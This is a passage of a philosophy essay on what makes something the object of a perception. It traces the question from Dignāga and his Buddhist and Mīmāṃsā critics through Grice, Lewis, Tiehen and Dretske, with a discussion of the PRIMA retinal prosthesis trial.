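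The notion of an aspect was especially useful to anyone who held, as the Dārṣṭāntikas did, that a cause always comes before its effect. If things last only a moment, the pot that acted on the eye no longer exists by the time the perception of it arises. The Sarvāstivādins could say that consciousness meets its object directly, because they held that the two exist together. The Dārṣṭāntikas needed something in the perception itself to connect it with the vanished object.

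Neither aspect nor causation is enough on its own to identify the object of a perception. Two blue pots from the same kiln may look exactly alike, so a perception of one has the aspect of both, and only its cause determines which pot you are looking at. But if causation were the only test, the eye, the light and the previous moment of consciousness would also count as objects of the perception, because they help cause it.

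What it means to have an aspect is less clear. If a perception of blue were itself blue, Vasubandhu would have moved Sorabji's coloured jelly from the eye into the mind. If it isn't blue, then having the aspect of blue seems to mean only that the perception presents something as blue, which is what we wanted to explain. Descartes's remark that an engraving can show a circle with an oval favours the second reading. On that reading, "aspect" is a useful name for content, but it doesn't explain how a mental event comes to have content.

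### Dignāga's test for an object

Dignāga (about 480 to 540) combined cause and aspect into a test. His *Investigation of the Object of Cognition* consists of eight verses with his own prose commentary. The Sanskrit original has not survived, but there are Tibetan and Chinese translations, and Sastri (1942), in *Ālambanaparīkṣā and Vṛtti*, gives an English version with notes from Vinītadeva, a commentator who worked around 700. Dignāga requires two things of an object-support:

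1. It must cause the cognition.
2. It must appear in the cognition, which means that the cognition arises with its form.

*Ten Moons* (Garfield, 2020) illustrates the test with someone who mistakes a distant bear for a person. The object of the experience isn't a person, because no person caused it, even though a person appears to the observer. It isn't a bear either, because the bear caused the experience but doesn't appear in it. Both conditions hold only when a bear causes the experience and appears in it.

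Dignāga applies the test to philosophers who believed that material things consist of atoms. Most of his Buddhist opponents also believed that only the atoms exist in the full sense, as substances. To them, a pot exists "conventionally", because people find it convenient to treat many atoms as one thing.

Dignāga argues that single atoms are not the objects of perception. They are real, so they can cause perceptions, but a pot does not look like tiny separate spheres to anyone. He compares atoms with the sense organs, which also cause a perception without appearing in it. If causing a perception were enough to be its object, we would see our own eyes whenever we saw anything.

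Suppose instead that the object is the whole collection of atoms. A collection does appear, since the pot looks like one extended thing. Dignāga replies that a collection isn't a substance and therefore can't cause anything. He compares it to the second moon that people see when their eyes are defective. Two moons appear to them, but no pair of moons produced the experience, because there is no such pair. The argument runs as follows:

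1. The object-support of a perception must be one of its causes.
2. Only what exists as a substance can be a cause.
3. A collection of atoms doesn't exist as a substance.
4. So a collection of atoms is not the object-support of any perception.

The double moon shows that something can appear in perception without causing it. The example doesn't support the second premise, on which most of the argument depends.

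A third proposal is that the atoms themselves have both features. Vinītadeva attributes it to Vāgbhaṭa, while Chu (2008), in *On Dignāga's Theory of the Object of Cognition*, reports that a Chinese commentator traced it to Saṅghabhadra. Its supporters say that everything has several characters and that we perceive only some of them at a time. On this view, an atom is minute, but atoms that lie close together and support one another also have a gross, combined form, which is what we see. This form can be a cause because it belongs to real atoms, and it also appears to us.

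The next line of the poem compares the form of a single atom to solidity, which atoms possess but the eye can't see. Vinītadeva attributes this line to the realists, who are explaining that we don't see atoms *as* atoms because each sense picks up only certain features of a thing. Lin attributes it to Dignāga, who is objecting that a feature's presence in the atoms doesn't guarantee that it will appear, since solidity can be present in them without appearing to the eye.

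A more serious objection is that if the combined form belongs to the atoms, a pot and a cup should look the same, because their atoms are of the same kind. The realist may answer that a pot has more atoms. According to Vinītadeva, that would explain why one vessel looks larger than another, but not why one looks like a pot and the other like a cup.

The realist then appeals to shape, which Lin counts as a fourth proposal. Everyone can see, for instance, that a pot has a neck and a cup doesn't. Dignāga accepts that the pot and the cup differ in shape but denies that their atoms do, since all atoms are equally small and spherical. The difference therefore belongs to the pot and the cup, which exist only by convention. As further evidence, he points out that the perception of a pot disappears if you take the pot apart atom by atom, whereas something fully real, such as a colour, goes on producing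 the perception of itself when you remove whatever accompanies it.

The Vaiśeṣikas, a non-Buddhist school, had an answer to the last point. They held that a pot is a substance distinct from its atoms, and that it comes into existence when the atoms join. Separating the atoms ends the perception because it destroys the pot, they said, but the pot was real while it lasted. Vinītadeva responds by asking how one pot can exist in many atoms, whether whole in each of them or only in part.

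Dignāga's realist opponent could also say more about arrangement than Dignāga allows. A pot's atoms are arranged differently from a cup's. The arrangement isn't a feature of any single atom and needn't be an additional substance, but it helps determine what happens, such as which parts of a lamp's light reach your eye and from what direction. If relations between atoms can affect the eye, the pot's shape can help cause a perception even though no atom has that shape.

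### An object inside the mind

Having rejected every external candidate, Dignāga concludes that the object-support is internal, a part of the cognition that appears as if it were outside. This part has the right appearance because it *is* the appearance, and Dignāga maintains that it is also a condition of the cognition. Vinītadeva's examples show that something can look external without being so. People with an eye disease see hairs and flies that aren't there, and the moon in a mirror seems to lie far below the surface, as though at the bottom of a well, though the mirror has no such depth.

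An obvious objection, which Dignāga recognizes, is that the inner object can't cause the cognition because it is part of the cognition and exists at the same time. He gives two answers. The first is that the object and the cognition are always present together and absent together, which he says is how logicians define cause and effect. The second is that the cause can come before the effect. The object that appears in one cognition leaves a power, or disposition, in the stream of consciousness, and this power later produces another cognition of the same sort.

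He also has to keep the Buddha's formula, in which the eye and visible forms are the causes of seeing, so he reinterprets the eye. He argues that we know a sense organ only by inferring from its effects that something gives us the ability to see, and nothing in those effects shows that it consists of matter. The "eye" can therefore be a power in consciousness, which makes both causes in the formula mental. On his account, this power and the inner object have been giving rise to each other since time without beginning.

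Dignāga argues for the inner object by elimination, so his argument depends on whether his list of external candidates is complete, whether his reasons for rejecting each one are sound, and whether the inner object passes the test that the others failed.

### The realists reply

Kumārila, a seventh-century philosopher of the Mīmāṃsā school, which defended the authority of the Vedas, thought that it fails. He argued that two things that exist at the same moment and independently of each other, like the left and right horns of a cow, can't be cause and effect, because nothing would determine which was the cause. His opponents had given a lamp and its light as an example of a cause and effect that exist together. Kumārila replied that the lamp comes first, by an interval too short to notice. He compared this to a needle going through a stack of a hundred lotus petals, which seems to pierce them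 all at once but must pierce them one after another.

He also rejects Dignāga's other answer, that an earlier cognition is the object of the present one. The earlier cognition would already be gone, so we ought to experience it as past, as we do in memory, but we see the pot as present.

This objection works best against the idea that we see the earlier object itself. Dignāga can reply that the past cognition leaves only a power behind, and that the object that appears now is new. But then he must explain how the new object causes the cognition it belongs to, and Kumārila's point about the horns applies again. *Dignāga on the Causality of Object-Support (Ālambana) and Śubhagupta's Refutation*, by Mao (2019), describes a later Buddhist attack on both of Dignāga's answers.

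Kumārila also denies that illusions and dreams lack external objects. Dreams present things we have met before, but in the wrong place and time. A torch whirled quickly in the dark looks like a ring of fire, but the torch is real. We seem to see a city in the sky because of the shape of the clouds and the houses we have seen before. For Kumārila, a cognition "without an object" really presents an object as other than it is. This account works well for the double moon, since there is a moon. It removes the suggestion that illusions count in Dignāga's favour, but it doesn't refute him, because he could say that the earlier experiences of houses were also internal.

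Kumārila's opponents argued that we know an object by means of a cognition, so we must be aware of the cognition first. He answered that the eye is a means of knowing colours, yet nobody has to perceive their own eye before seeing a colour. Likewise, the parking unit doesn't have to perceive its echo times before it can detect an obstacle.

Śubhagupta (c. 720–780) was a Buddhist who defended the existence of external objects. His *Verses on the Establishment of External Objects* survive only in Tibetan, and *On the Nature of Things* (Saccone 2018) edits and translates about sixty of them. He calls Dignāga's argument from the double moon inconclusive. He asks how an aggregate can be unreal when atoms of the same kind have come together and perform a single task. "Aggregate" is just a name for those atoms. Similarly, twenty people can launch a boat that none of them could move alone, and the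 group is just those twenty people.

This is a strong objection to Dignāga's second premise. If "the collection causes the perception" means only that the atoms cause it together, then the causes are all substances, and Dignāga has no reason to reject them. He comes close to accepting joint causes in a later work, the *Compendium of Valid Cognition*, in a passage Chu discusses, where he says that many substances together produce a perception. An early critic accused Dignāga of contradicting the *Investigation*. Chu defends him by arguing that he takes the object to be internal in the *Compendium* too.

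Śubhagupta still has to explain why many atoms look like one smooth blue surface. He uses a comparison that other Buddhists would find hard to reject. They all agree that a candle flame, like anything else, is a series of brief, very similar events that people mistake for one lasting thing. He says people make the same sort of mistake in space when they take a spread of similar atoms for a single blue thing. We don't notice the individual moments of the flame either, yet nobody concludes that we don't see the flame. He adds that atoms never occur singly, so we shouldn't expect them to appear singly.

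Dignāga can still object to this reply that his second condition isn't met, because atoms cause the perception but a continuous surface appears. Śubhagupta avoids this objection by placing the error after the perception. On his account, the senses take in many atoms of the same kind, and thought then judges them to be one. He can say this partly because, as *Śubhagupta on the Cognitive Process* (2014) reports, he denies that images of objects appear in cognition. Without such images, he has no place for the aspect that Vasubandhu used to explain why a perception is of the object and not the eye.

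### Two conditions without idealism

Realists can keep both of Dignāga's conditions and still reject his conclusion that the object is internal. They can count things that act jointly, in a certain arrangement, as causes. They can also relax the requirement that the object appear, since it seems enough that *some* features of the cause appear. Dignāga requires the cause to appear as it fundamentally is, so atoms would have to look like atoms. But it would be odd to deny that we see a television screen just because its separate dots look like a smooth picture from a distance.

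The example of the bear supports this weaker requirement. On the strict version, someone who mistakes the bear for a human being perceives neither, so there is nothing for them to be mistaken about. It is more natural to say that they see the bear and perceive its size and position more or less correctly, but misrepresent what kind of thing it is. We can then distinguish the object of a perception, which the cause helps determine, from its content, which may be false of that object.

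Several Tibetan commentators moved in this direction. Garfield describes three members of the Geluk school who take Dignāga to be an idealist, reject his idealism, and keep much of his analysis. The contemporary scholar Yeshes Thabkhas holds that when a person sees double, the percept is the single moon but they apprehend a double moon, which a realist would describe as a perception of one moon that presents two.

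An earlier commentator, Ngawang Dendar (1759 to 1840), had denied that even the single moon causes the double vision. In Garfield's version of the example, you see two moons after drinking too much, and you explain this by the drink and not by anything in the sky. Garfield considers the objection that the real moon is still one of the causes, and answers that Dendar is interested in the cause that explains the experience. But the drink explains only why you see two moons instead of one. You see a moon at all, and see it in that part of the sky, because of the real moon. So Dendar is right about the doubling, but the moon can still be the object of the experience.

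The third Gungtang Rinpoche (1762 to 1823) questioned whether there is an inner object at all. When a mirror reflects the moon, there seems to be a moon inside it, but there is only a mirror reflecting in a certain way. Garfield compares this to dancing a jig, where the jig isn't a separate thing that the dancer acts on. If perceiving is similar, Dignāga has mistaken a way of perceiving for a thing perceived. That would also count against the sense-data of modern philosophy.

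Dignāga's view also makes error hard to explain. If the object of every perception is internal, then someone who sees two moons has two moons as their object, and their perception matches it perfectly. Yeshes Thabkhas concludes that Dignāga can only appeal to practice, in which a single moon does what it appears able to do and a double moon doesn't. Śubhagupta had proposed a similar standard, on which a cognition is free of error if it remains reliable at other places and times and for other people. He also asked why an idealist who regards waking life as a kind of dream still tries to avoid losing his head. A realist can explain why seeing a single moon passes the practical test by saying that there is one moon. An idealist can accept the test, but has no simple explanation of why some perceptions pass it.

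The weaker requirement creates its own problem. The image on the retina is also a cause of seeing the bear, and it has roughly the bear's outline, so some of its features appear too. One reply is to consider everything that appears. The observer sees a large animal on the far side of a clearing, whereas the retinal image is small and inside the eye.

Dignāga's two conditions also separate the stages of a camera system. Photons that strike the chip cause the reading, but they don't appear in the output, just as the eye doesn't appear in what we see. If the output is the label "pedestrian" at a certain position in the road, a pedestrian appears in it. If a person standing there caused the label, both conditions hold, and the system detected that person. If a life-size figure on a poster caused the label, a pedestrian still appears in the output but, like the second moon, is not among its causes.

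## A light meter and a prosthetic eye

Suppose a real pedestrian is standing behind the life-size poster, hidden from the camera. The label "pedestrian" is now correct, and its position is right to within a step, but the system still hasn't detected the person, because the printed figure alone caused the label. A human experience can similarly match a scene by luck, and philosophers call such an experience a *veridical hallucination*. Such cases are the main evidence for the *causal theory of perception*, the view that you perceive a thing only if it causes your experience.

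### A clock, a pillar and some torches

Grice (1961) gave the causal theory its modern form in *The Causal Theory of Perception*. His version doesn't require the private inner items that sense-datum theorists posit. When he speaks of somebody's "sense-impression" of a clock, he means only that it looks to that person as if there is a clock.

He asks what else has to be true for that person, X, to see a clock on the shelf. There must be a clock there, in front of X's eyes. But suppose an expert stimulates X's brain so that it looks to her as if there is a clock on the shelf, and it would still look that way if the clock were removed. He thinks we would deny that X sees the clock, because the clock plays no part in producing her impression. In his other case, you seem to see a pillar ahead, and there is one, but a mirror between you and it reflects a similar pillar from somewhere else. You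 see the reflected pillar, and the natural explanation is that only the reflected one affects how things look to you.

But your eyes and the sun also help cause your impressions, and you don't see them whenever you see a pillar. This is Vasubandhu's problem about the eye and the pot. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested that the thing you see is a cause that affects only part of what you see. A change in the pillar would alter only some of your impressions, whereas a change in the sun or your eyes would alter all of them. Grice replies with the example of a dark night on which several concealed torches each light up a different object. If somebody tampers with one torch, only the object it lights looks different. Price's test would therefore count the torch as something you see, even though it is concealed.

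Grice himself proposes pointing to a clear case. You see a thing if it causes your impression in the same kind of way that your hand does when you look at it in good light, and specialists can find out what that way is. He keeps light waves and retinas out of the definition because people can use the word "see" perfectly well without knowing about either.

This may leave too much to the specialists. An expert on optics can describe what the hand and the lamp each contribute to the light that reaches your eye, but optics doesn't single out the hand as the thing you see. Dignāga's second condition would single it out, since it looks to you as if there is a hand and not as if there is a lamp. But Grice is wary of relying on likeness, because we can see things through rough glass that makes them unrecognisable.

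### Whether causation is part of the concept of seeing

Grice and P. F. Strawson held that the causal requirement is a conceptual truth, which anybody who understands what seeing is already grasps, at least implicitly. Snowdon (1981), in *Perception, vision, and causation*, objected that the causal theorist assumes a clock is separate from its looking to X as if there is a clock, so that the first can cause the second. But "it looks to X as if there is a clock" might be true either because X is hallucinating or because a clock is visually present to her. In the second case, the clock is part of the state that the sentence reports, as Bob is part of Ann's being married to Bob, and it is hard to see how the clock could cause a state that includes it.

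Philosophers now call this view *disjunctivism*. Snowdon only had to show that somebody who understands the word "see" can coherently accept it, not that it is true. If somebody can, then the causal requirement isn't something that everybody who understands the word already knows. The requirement could still be true as a discovery, like the fact that water is H₂O.

In *The Evidence of our Senses*, Hyman raises another objection to the causal theory. If Strawson is right, believing that you can see a table is the same as believing that a table is causing your visual experience. Beliefs about causes usually need evidence, except perhaps when we can watch the cause produce its effect, as when a boulder flattens a hut. Hyman argues that we can't watch a table produce an experience, and that the causal theory has no satisfactory account of what our evidence would be.

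Neither objection gives a reason to think that X sees the clock while the expert stimulates her brain. Both also have less force for machines. The figure in the parking unit is the same pattern of charge whether a wall or a neighbour's pulse produced it, so it is clearly a separate state that the wall can cause.

Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2016), in *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception*, tested whether people without philosophical training share Grice's verdicts. They recruited 140 people, mostly students, at the University of Warwick, then excluded seven who had studied philosophy and 65 who got a comprehension question wrong, leaving 68. Each participant read six short stories in random order and rated their agreement with a statement that they would see the object in question, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 10 (agree strongly).

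| Story | What happens | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A mirror stands in front of a pillar and reflects an identical one | 2.1 |
| Dog | A headset covers your eyes and shows you an identical dog that is behind you | 2.4 |
| Elephant | You look at a tomato, but a drug makes you experience an elephant | 2.6 |
| Clock | A scientist stimulates your brain so that you seem to see a clock, and a matching clock is there | 4.4 |
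| Snake | A drug makes you seem to see a snake, and a matching snake is there | 4.7 |
| Tomato | You look at a tomato in the normal way | 9.4 |

Most participants agreed with Grice about the pillar and the dog, but they split over the clock and the snake. The most common rating for both was 1, followed by 10, which 15 per cent gave for the clock and 21 per cent for the snake. Telling participants in two of the stories that the experience would have been the same without the object made no significant difference. Roberts and colleagues conclude that ordinary judgement strongly supports only a "no blocker" condition, which requires that no physical thing stand in the way of what you see.

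The split is evidence against the view that every competent speaker recognises the causal requirement, but it is weaker evidence that people reject it. The clock story doesn't mention whether light from the clock still reaches your eyes, so a reader could suppose that you see the clock normally while the scientist also stimulates your brain. The mirror and headset stories rule out that reading, which may be why they got lower ratings.

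### The light meter

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) asks what it takes to see at all, leaving aside which object a person sees. His first answer is that someone sees if and only if the scene before their eyes causes a matching visual experience. An experience matches the scene to the extent that its content is correct. This definition fits everyday cases. It also correctly excludes someone who hallucinates a scene they remember from long ago, because that scene caused the experience but is no longer before their eyes.

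The view that seeing is having an experience that matches the scene and is caused by it fails in stranger cases. Suppose a wizard in front of you casts a spell that makes you hallucinate at random, and by chance you hallucinate a wizard casting a spell. Or suppose a blind man has electrodes in his brain that always produce the same experience, of a certain sort of landscape. A light meter on his head turns them on whenever the scene's average brightness exceeds a threshold, and one bright day he happens to face such a landscape. In both cases the scene causes an experience that matches it, but the person doesn't see the scene.

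A follower of Grice could say that the light meter isn't part of the normal process by which a scene causes an experience. Lewis thinks requiring the normal process would exclude too much. We might discover that a few people's visual systems detect edges where everyone else's measure light point by point, and we wouldn't conclude that those people had been blind all along. He also imagines a prosthetic eye, in which a small television camera on the head feeds a computer that stimulates the brain through electrodes to produce experiences that match the scene. He thinks its owner sees, although very little of the normal process remains.

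For Lewis, the difference lies in what would have happened if the scene had been different. If a red bus had been parked in front of the landscape, the owner of the prosthetic eye would have had an experience of a red bus. The man with the light meter would have had the same landscape experience, or none if the bus made the scene too dark. The difference doesn't depend on how often the device gets things right. The man with the light meter could be lucky every day for years and still not see. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might work only once, but its owner would see that one time.

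### How much has to depend on the scene

Lewis therefore requires a pattern of counterfactual dependence, and he specifies it exactly. There must be a large class of possible scenes before the subject's eyes, which divides into many subclasses. The subclasses don't overlap, and together they make up the whole class. Then:

1. any scene in the large class would cause a visual experience that closely matches it; and
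2. any two scenes in different subclasses would cause different visual experiences.

Scenes in the *same* subclass may cause the same experience, because they may differ only in ways that the person can't see. The requirement that scenes in different subclasses cause different experiences is there to rule out cases like darkness. A pitch-dark kitchen and a pitch-dark cathedral would both give you a matching experience, since the little that the experience represents is true of both. But both would give you the same experience, and someone who could have no other visual experience couldn't tell anything apart by sight.

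The class has to be large, but it can leave some scenes out. You can see now even though a powerful laser beam shone into your eyes would have blinded you at once. Lewis also imagines that he can't stand the sight of the Martians he has to do business with, so a hypnotist makes every Martian look to him like a black cat. He still sees perfectly well when no Martians are around.

The condition comes in degrees, depending on how large the class of scenes is, how many subclasses it has, and how close the match is. Lewis accepts that this leaves no sharp line between seeing and veridical hallucination. He expects doubtful cases in partial blindness and crude prosthetic vision.

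If we replace "visual experience" with "stored figure", the parking unit does fairly well within its narrow subject. Across its working range it would store a different figure for each of many distances, and at 20 °C each figure would be about right. A security light that comes on when something warm moves past has only two states, so it does hardly better than the light meter.

### A screen and a censor

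An experience can match a wide range of scenes without depending on them. Suppose you are hallucinating at random, and the state of your brain a few seconds earlier determines each hallucination. A computer monitors your brain, predicts each hallucination, and displays a matching scene on a screen in front of you. Your experience then agrees with whatever appears on the screen. We might even reason that if the screen had shown a ship, the computer must have predicted a ship, and so you would have been hallucinating one.

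Lewis calls this *backtracking*, because it goes from an effect back to its cause and then forward to another effect. It doesn't show that the screen influences you. Your earlier brain states cause both the picture and the experience, and somebody who switched off half the lights would change the picture without changing your experience. So you don't see the screen, even though your experience carries a great deal of information about it, since anyone who knew what you were experiencing could work out what the screen was showing. This kind of information is enough for Level 1 representation in Baker and colleagues' scheme, but not for perception.

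The censor is a harder case. Your eyes are working normally, and a red door in front of you causes you to experience a red door. But a censor is standing by to make sure you have exactly that experience, whatever the scene. Because the door is red, the censor does nothing. If the door had been green, the censor would have given you the experience of a red door by other means. Lewis admits that this closely resembles seeing but denies that it is seeing, because you can't tell scenes apart by sight. He thinks the match between your experience and the scene is a lucky accident, as it was with the light meter.

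Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, answers that you clearly do see the door, and reports that most of the people he consulted agreed. Bruce Le Catt was Lewis, writing under his cat's name. He corrects the account by considering the steps between the door and the experience. Suppose the censor checks the scene at the start but can intervene only after the signal in your optic nerve has passed.

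- If the door had been green, the signal in the nerve would have been the one for a green door.
- If the signal for a green door had somehow occurred while the door was red, you would have experienced a green door. The censor had already registered a red door and would have stayed idle.

The signal therefore depends on the scene and the experience depends on the signal, although the experience doesn't depend on the scene. Le Catt calls this *stepwise* dependence and considers it enough for seeing. The light meter case still doesn't count as seeing, because the signal to the electrodes has only two values, on and off. Le Catt acknowledges that if the censor is built into the visual system itself, the case is unclear both intuitively and under the new condition.

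Each version of the condition seems right for a different purpose. Suppose a parking unit has a fault that would replace any reading other than 2.0 with 2.0. When the wall is two metres away, the unit measures the distance properly and the fault changes nothing. Le Catt's version explains why this is a genuine measurement, while Lewis's original version explains why nobody should rely on the unit.

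### Whether something has to arrive from the object

In *Perception as Controlled Hallucination*, Justin Tiehen draws a different lesson from the censor. He starts from the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two concepts of causation. A *difference-making* cause is, roughly, one without which the effect wouldn't have happened. A *productive* cause brings about its effect through a physical process that transfers something such as energy. A cause is usually both, but when a plant dies because the gardener didn't water it, his failure is only a difference-making cause, because no energy passed from him to the plant.

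Tiehen argues that perception needs a productive cause. Light from the door delivers energy to your eyes whether or not a censor is waiting, so you see the door. He contrasts this with a case in which X wears an apparatus that stimulates her brain so that she seems to see a clock on the shelf. A detector in the shelf would shut the apparatus off if the clock weren't there. The clock is there, so the detector sends no signal. X's experience depends on the clock, since she wouldn't have it otherwise, but no energy passes from the clock to her experience. Tiehen finds it obvious that she doesn't see the clock, because it is hard to believe that adding a detector that sends her nothing could turn a hallucination into sight.

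Lewis could agree that X doesn't see, but his reason would be that her apparatus can produce only one experience or none, so it does no better than the light meter. A fairer test would use an apparatus that can produce thousands of different experiences and a detector that blocks all of them except the one that matches the shelf. X could then read the time, notice a vase beside the clock and reach for either, so it is much less obvious that she would be hallucinating.

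The human retina already works partly in this way. Rods and cones release a chemical messenger steadily in the dark, and light makes them release less of it. ON bipolar cells, a large class of the cells they connect to, become active when its level drops. If every link in the chain had to transfer energy from the object for us to see it, this link would fail, and much of ordinary sight would count as hallucination.

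Tiehen accepts a conclusion of that sort about *predictive processing*, a theory of the brain in which higher levels of the visual system predict the incoming signal and lower levels send back only the errors. When a prediction is right, the higher level receives nothing. Tiehen compares the higher level to a prisoner who has to guess what his mother wrote in a letter, and whose guards pass on only the parts he got wrong. If he guesses the whole letter, he receives nothing from her. On the productive theory, an accurate visual experience of this kind is a veridical hallucination, but a *controlled* one, because a wrong prediction would have been corrected.

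He leaves open several ways to avoid the conclusion. Perhaps a whole experience can be in contact with an object although some of its parts aren't, just as a baseball touches the bat although its far side doesn't. Or perhaps the conclusion is so hard to accept that we should give up the productive theory. The retina gives us a reason to give it up, or at least not to apply it to every stage. The prisoner also learns something from the guard's silence if he knows the rule, because any mistake would have brought him a piece of the letter.

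### A prosthetic eye with 378 pixels

Surgeons have implanted a real, low-resolution device that resembles Lewis's prosthetic eye. The device, Science Corporation's PRIMA system, is for people with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of macular degeneration that destroys the light-sensitive cells in the centre of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, a pocket computer processes the picture, and a projector on the glasses shines it into the eye as near-infrared light. Under the retina, a chip two millimetres square converts the light into electric pulses. Each of its 378 pixels stimulates nearby bipolar cells, and the surviving layers of the retina pass the signal to the brain.

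Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, report a trial of 38 people, with an average age of 79, at 17 sites in five European countries. Each had an acuity of 20/320 or worse in the eye that received the implant, so they had to stand within 20 feet of letters that a normal eye can read at 320 feet. Of the 32 people the team could test after a year, 26 (81 per cent) had improved by at least ten letters on a standard eye chart when using the system. The average gain was 24.5 letters, and individual results ranged from 16 letters lost to 59 gained. Without the system's glasses, average acuity was the same as before the operation. At home, 27 participants could read letters, numbers and words with the system.

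Nineteen participants also had a total of 26 serious adverse events, most commonly raised pressure in the eye. Most of the events cleared up within two months. The trial had no control group. A questionnaire about the effects of poor sight on daily life showed no change. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), European regulators approved the system in July 2026, and in October it was still awaiting clearance in the United States.

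An eye chart is a fairly good test of Lewis's condition, because it presents many different scenes and shows whether a person's answers vary with them in the right way. The comparison without the glasses suggests that the improvement came through the camera and the chip, not from practice with the chart.

The system can handle a large class of scenes, but the chip covers only a small part of the visual field. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* (Kochnev Goldstein, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives 288 micrometres of retina for each degree of vision, so the two-millimetre chip covers about seven degrees. Users still have whatever natural vision remains around the edge.

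As for subclasses, 378 pixels, each either on or off, could form 2³⁷⁸ patterns, or about 6 × 10¹¹³. Users can tell apart only a tiny fraction of these, but they can distinguish letters, words and up to seven levels of brightness. Daniel Palanker, a senior member of the trial team, says in Stanford Medicine's *Eye prosthesis is the first to restore sight lost to macular degeneration* that earlier devices basically gave people sensitivity to light, not the ability to see shapes. If that is right, those devices were much closer to the light meter.

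The match is looser. When Holz and colleagues displayed test shapes directly on the glasses, bypassing the camera, acuity averaged 20/417, the limit set by the size of the pixels. Users see in shades of white and have trouble with faces. Three described faces to the researchers as "cloud white" or "completely blurred", although one could make out the hair and the direction the person was facing. A blurred experience may be correct as far as it goes if it leaves the features of a face unspecified, but an experience of a face as smooth and white would be wrong.

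Users can also magnify the picture up to twelve times, and with this and other adjustments some could read print at 20/42. The letters then appear in the right shape but perhaps at the wrong size. Lewis mentions people whose experiences are systematically wrong but who know how to work out the truth from them, and he doesn't decide whether they see. A PRIMA user who knows the zoom is on is in roughly that position about size, though not shape.

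Kochnev Goldstein and colleagues propose using software to make faces easier to read by finding the eyebrows, irises and lips in the camera's picture and drawing them more boldly before projection. In their tests on sighted people viewing simulated prosthetic vision, such enhancements made emotions easier to recognise. The projected picture would be less faithful to the light from the face, but the experience could match the face better. The software could also introduce a new kind of error by drawing a smile that wasn't there.

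By Lewis's condition, then, people who read with PRIMA see. When they look at a face, they are nearer to his doubtful cases.

### The content that matching requires

An experience can match a scene only if it already represents something. Lewis openly accepts this and explains matching by content, not resemblance. He takes the content of an experience to be, roughly, the content of the belief it tends to produce. Because Sherlock Holmes will believe more on the basis of an experience than Watson will, Lewis counts only the beliefs that it would produce in almost everyone. He thus explains the content of experience by the content of belief, but he doesn't explain why a belief is about one thing and not another.

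In Lewis's light meter case, the experience matches the scene only by luck, because Lewis stipulates that the electrodes produce the experience of a landscape. If they produced only an experience of brightness, it would be correct every time, and the man would have a very crude light detector. The meter, threshold and wires could all stay the same, and the electrodes would come on for exactly the same scenes. Only the content of the experience would differ. Counterfactual dependence is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the match is lucky in one and reliable in the other. If we replace the man's experience with a single wire that carries a current in bright light, Lewis's condition doesn't determine whether the current represents brightness, a landscape or nothing.

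## A magnetic bacterium and a frog

The current in that wire carries information about brightness, because the scene is more likely to be bright when the current flows. The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build a theory of the mind from states like this one. He found that information alone can't explain how a state could be wrong, so he turned to the state's function. Philosophers who followed him disagree about what a state's function is.

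### Information without error

Dretske's definition of information is strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains it, a state of type R *indicates* a condition C if and only if:

1. C in fact obtains; and
2. the probability of C given R is one, or P(C | R) = 1, as long as certain background conditions hold.

In a street where only visitors press doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that somebody is at the door. Dretske imagines that people start making the buttons out of nuts, so that squirrels press them too. The bell then no longer indicates a visitor, even when a visitor is pressing it, because the probability of a visitor given a ring has fallen below one. A ring caused by a squirrel carries no information about visitors, so it can't carry false information about them, and "misindication" is impossible by definition.

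Suppose a cell in a frog's eye fires only for flies and for lead pellets that an experimenter throws, and that nine firings in ten are for flies:

- P(fly | firing) = 0.9
- P(pellet | firing) = 0.1
- P(fly or pellet | firing) = 1

Of these three conditions, the cell can indicate only "fly or pellet", so responding to a pellet can't be an error. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. It also affects the simpler theory that a state represents whatever causes it. On that theory, if you mistake crumpled paper for a cat, your cat-representation must represent cats or crumpled paper, so you weren't mistaken. The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a man whose friend's talk about a childhood dog reminds him of his childhood cat. The theory would add talk of dogs to what his thought of a cat represents.

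A looser definition, on which a state carries information about whatever it makes more probable, doesn't help much. The frog's cell would then carry information about both flies and pellets. Saying that a state represents its most probable cause has a problem too, because a beaver's tail slap can mean danger even if the beaver slaps the water at ten harmless noises for every predator. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián examine newer theories of this kind and argue that they still don't fully solve the problem of error, because they rely on information alone.

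In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a state could likewise have the function of indicating flies but fail to do so. Most philosophers who take this approach, known as *teleosemantics*, explain functions by history. Hearts both pump blood and thump, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so only pumping is the heart's function.

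Fodor thought this idea was hard to combine with the strict definition. Natural selection can favour a state for indicating flies only if it sometimes did indicate them. But if the probability has to be one, a single pellet in the ancestral pond would mean that the state never indicated flies there. So the frog's ancestors could not have made the mistakes that the theory is meant to allow for. Dretske could exclude the pellet from the background conditions, but he would need a reason other than that it leads to error.

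### The bacterium

Dretske's test case was a bacterium that lives in water and does badly in oxygen. A chain of tiny magnetic crystals inside it, called magnetosomes, lines it up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down, toward mud and less oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium lines up with that instead and may swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be one.

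Whether it is a mistake depends on what the alignment represents.

| Possible content of the alignment | Northern water | Bar magnet pointing it upward | Moved to the southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The local magnetic field runs this way | true | true | true |
| The earth's magnetic north is this way | true | false | true |
| Water with less oxygen is this way | true | false | false |

Dretske thought the magnets' function could support any of these descriptions. The magnets helped the bacterium's ancestors by following the local field, which led them away from oxygen. If their function is only to indicate the local field, they remain accurate even when the bar magnet leads the bacterium to its death.

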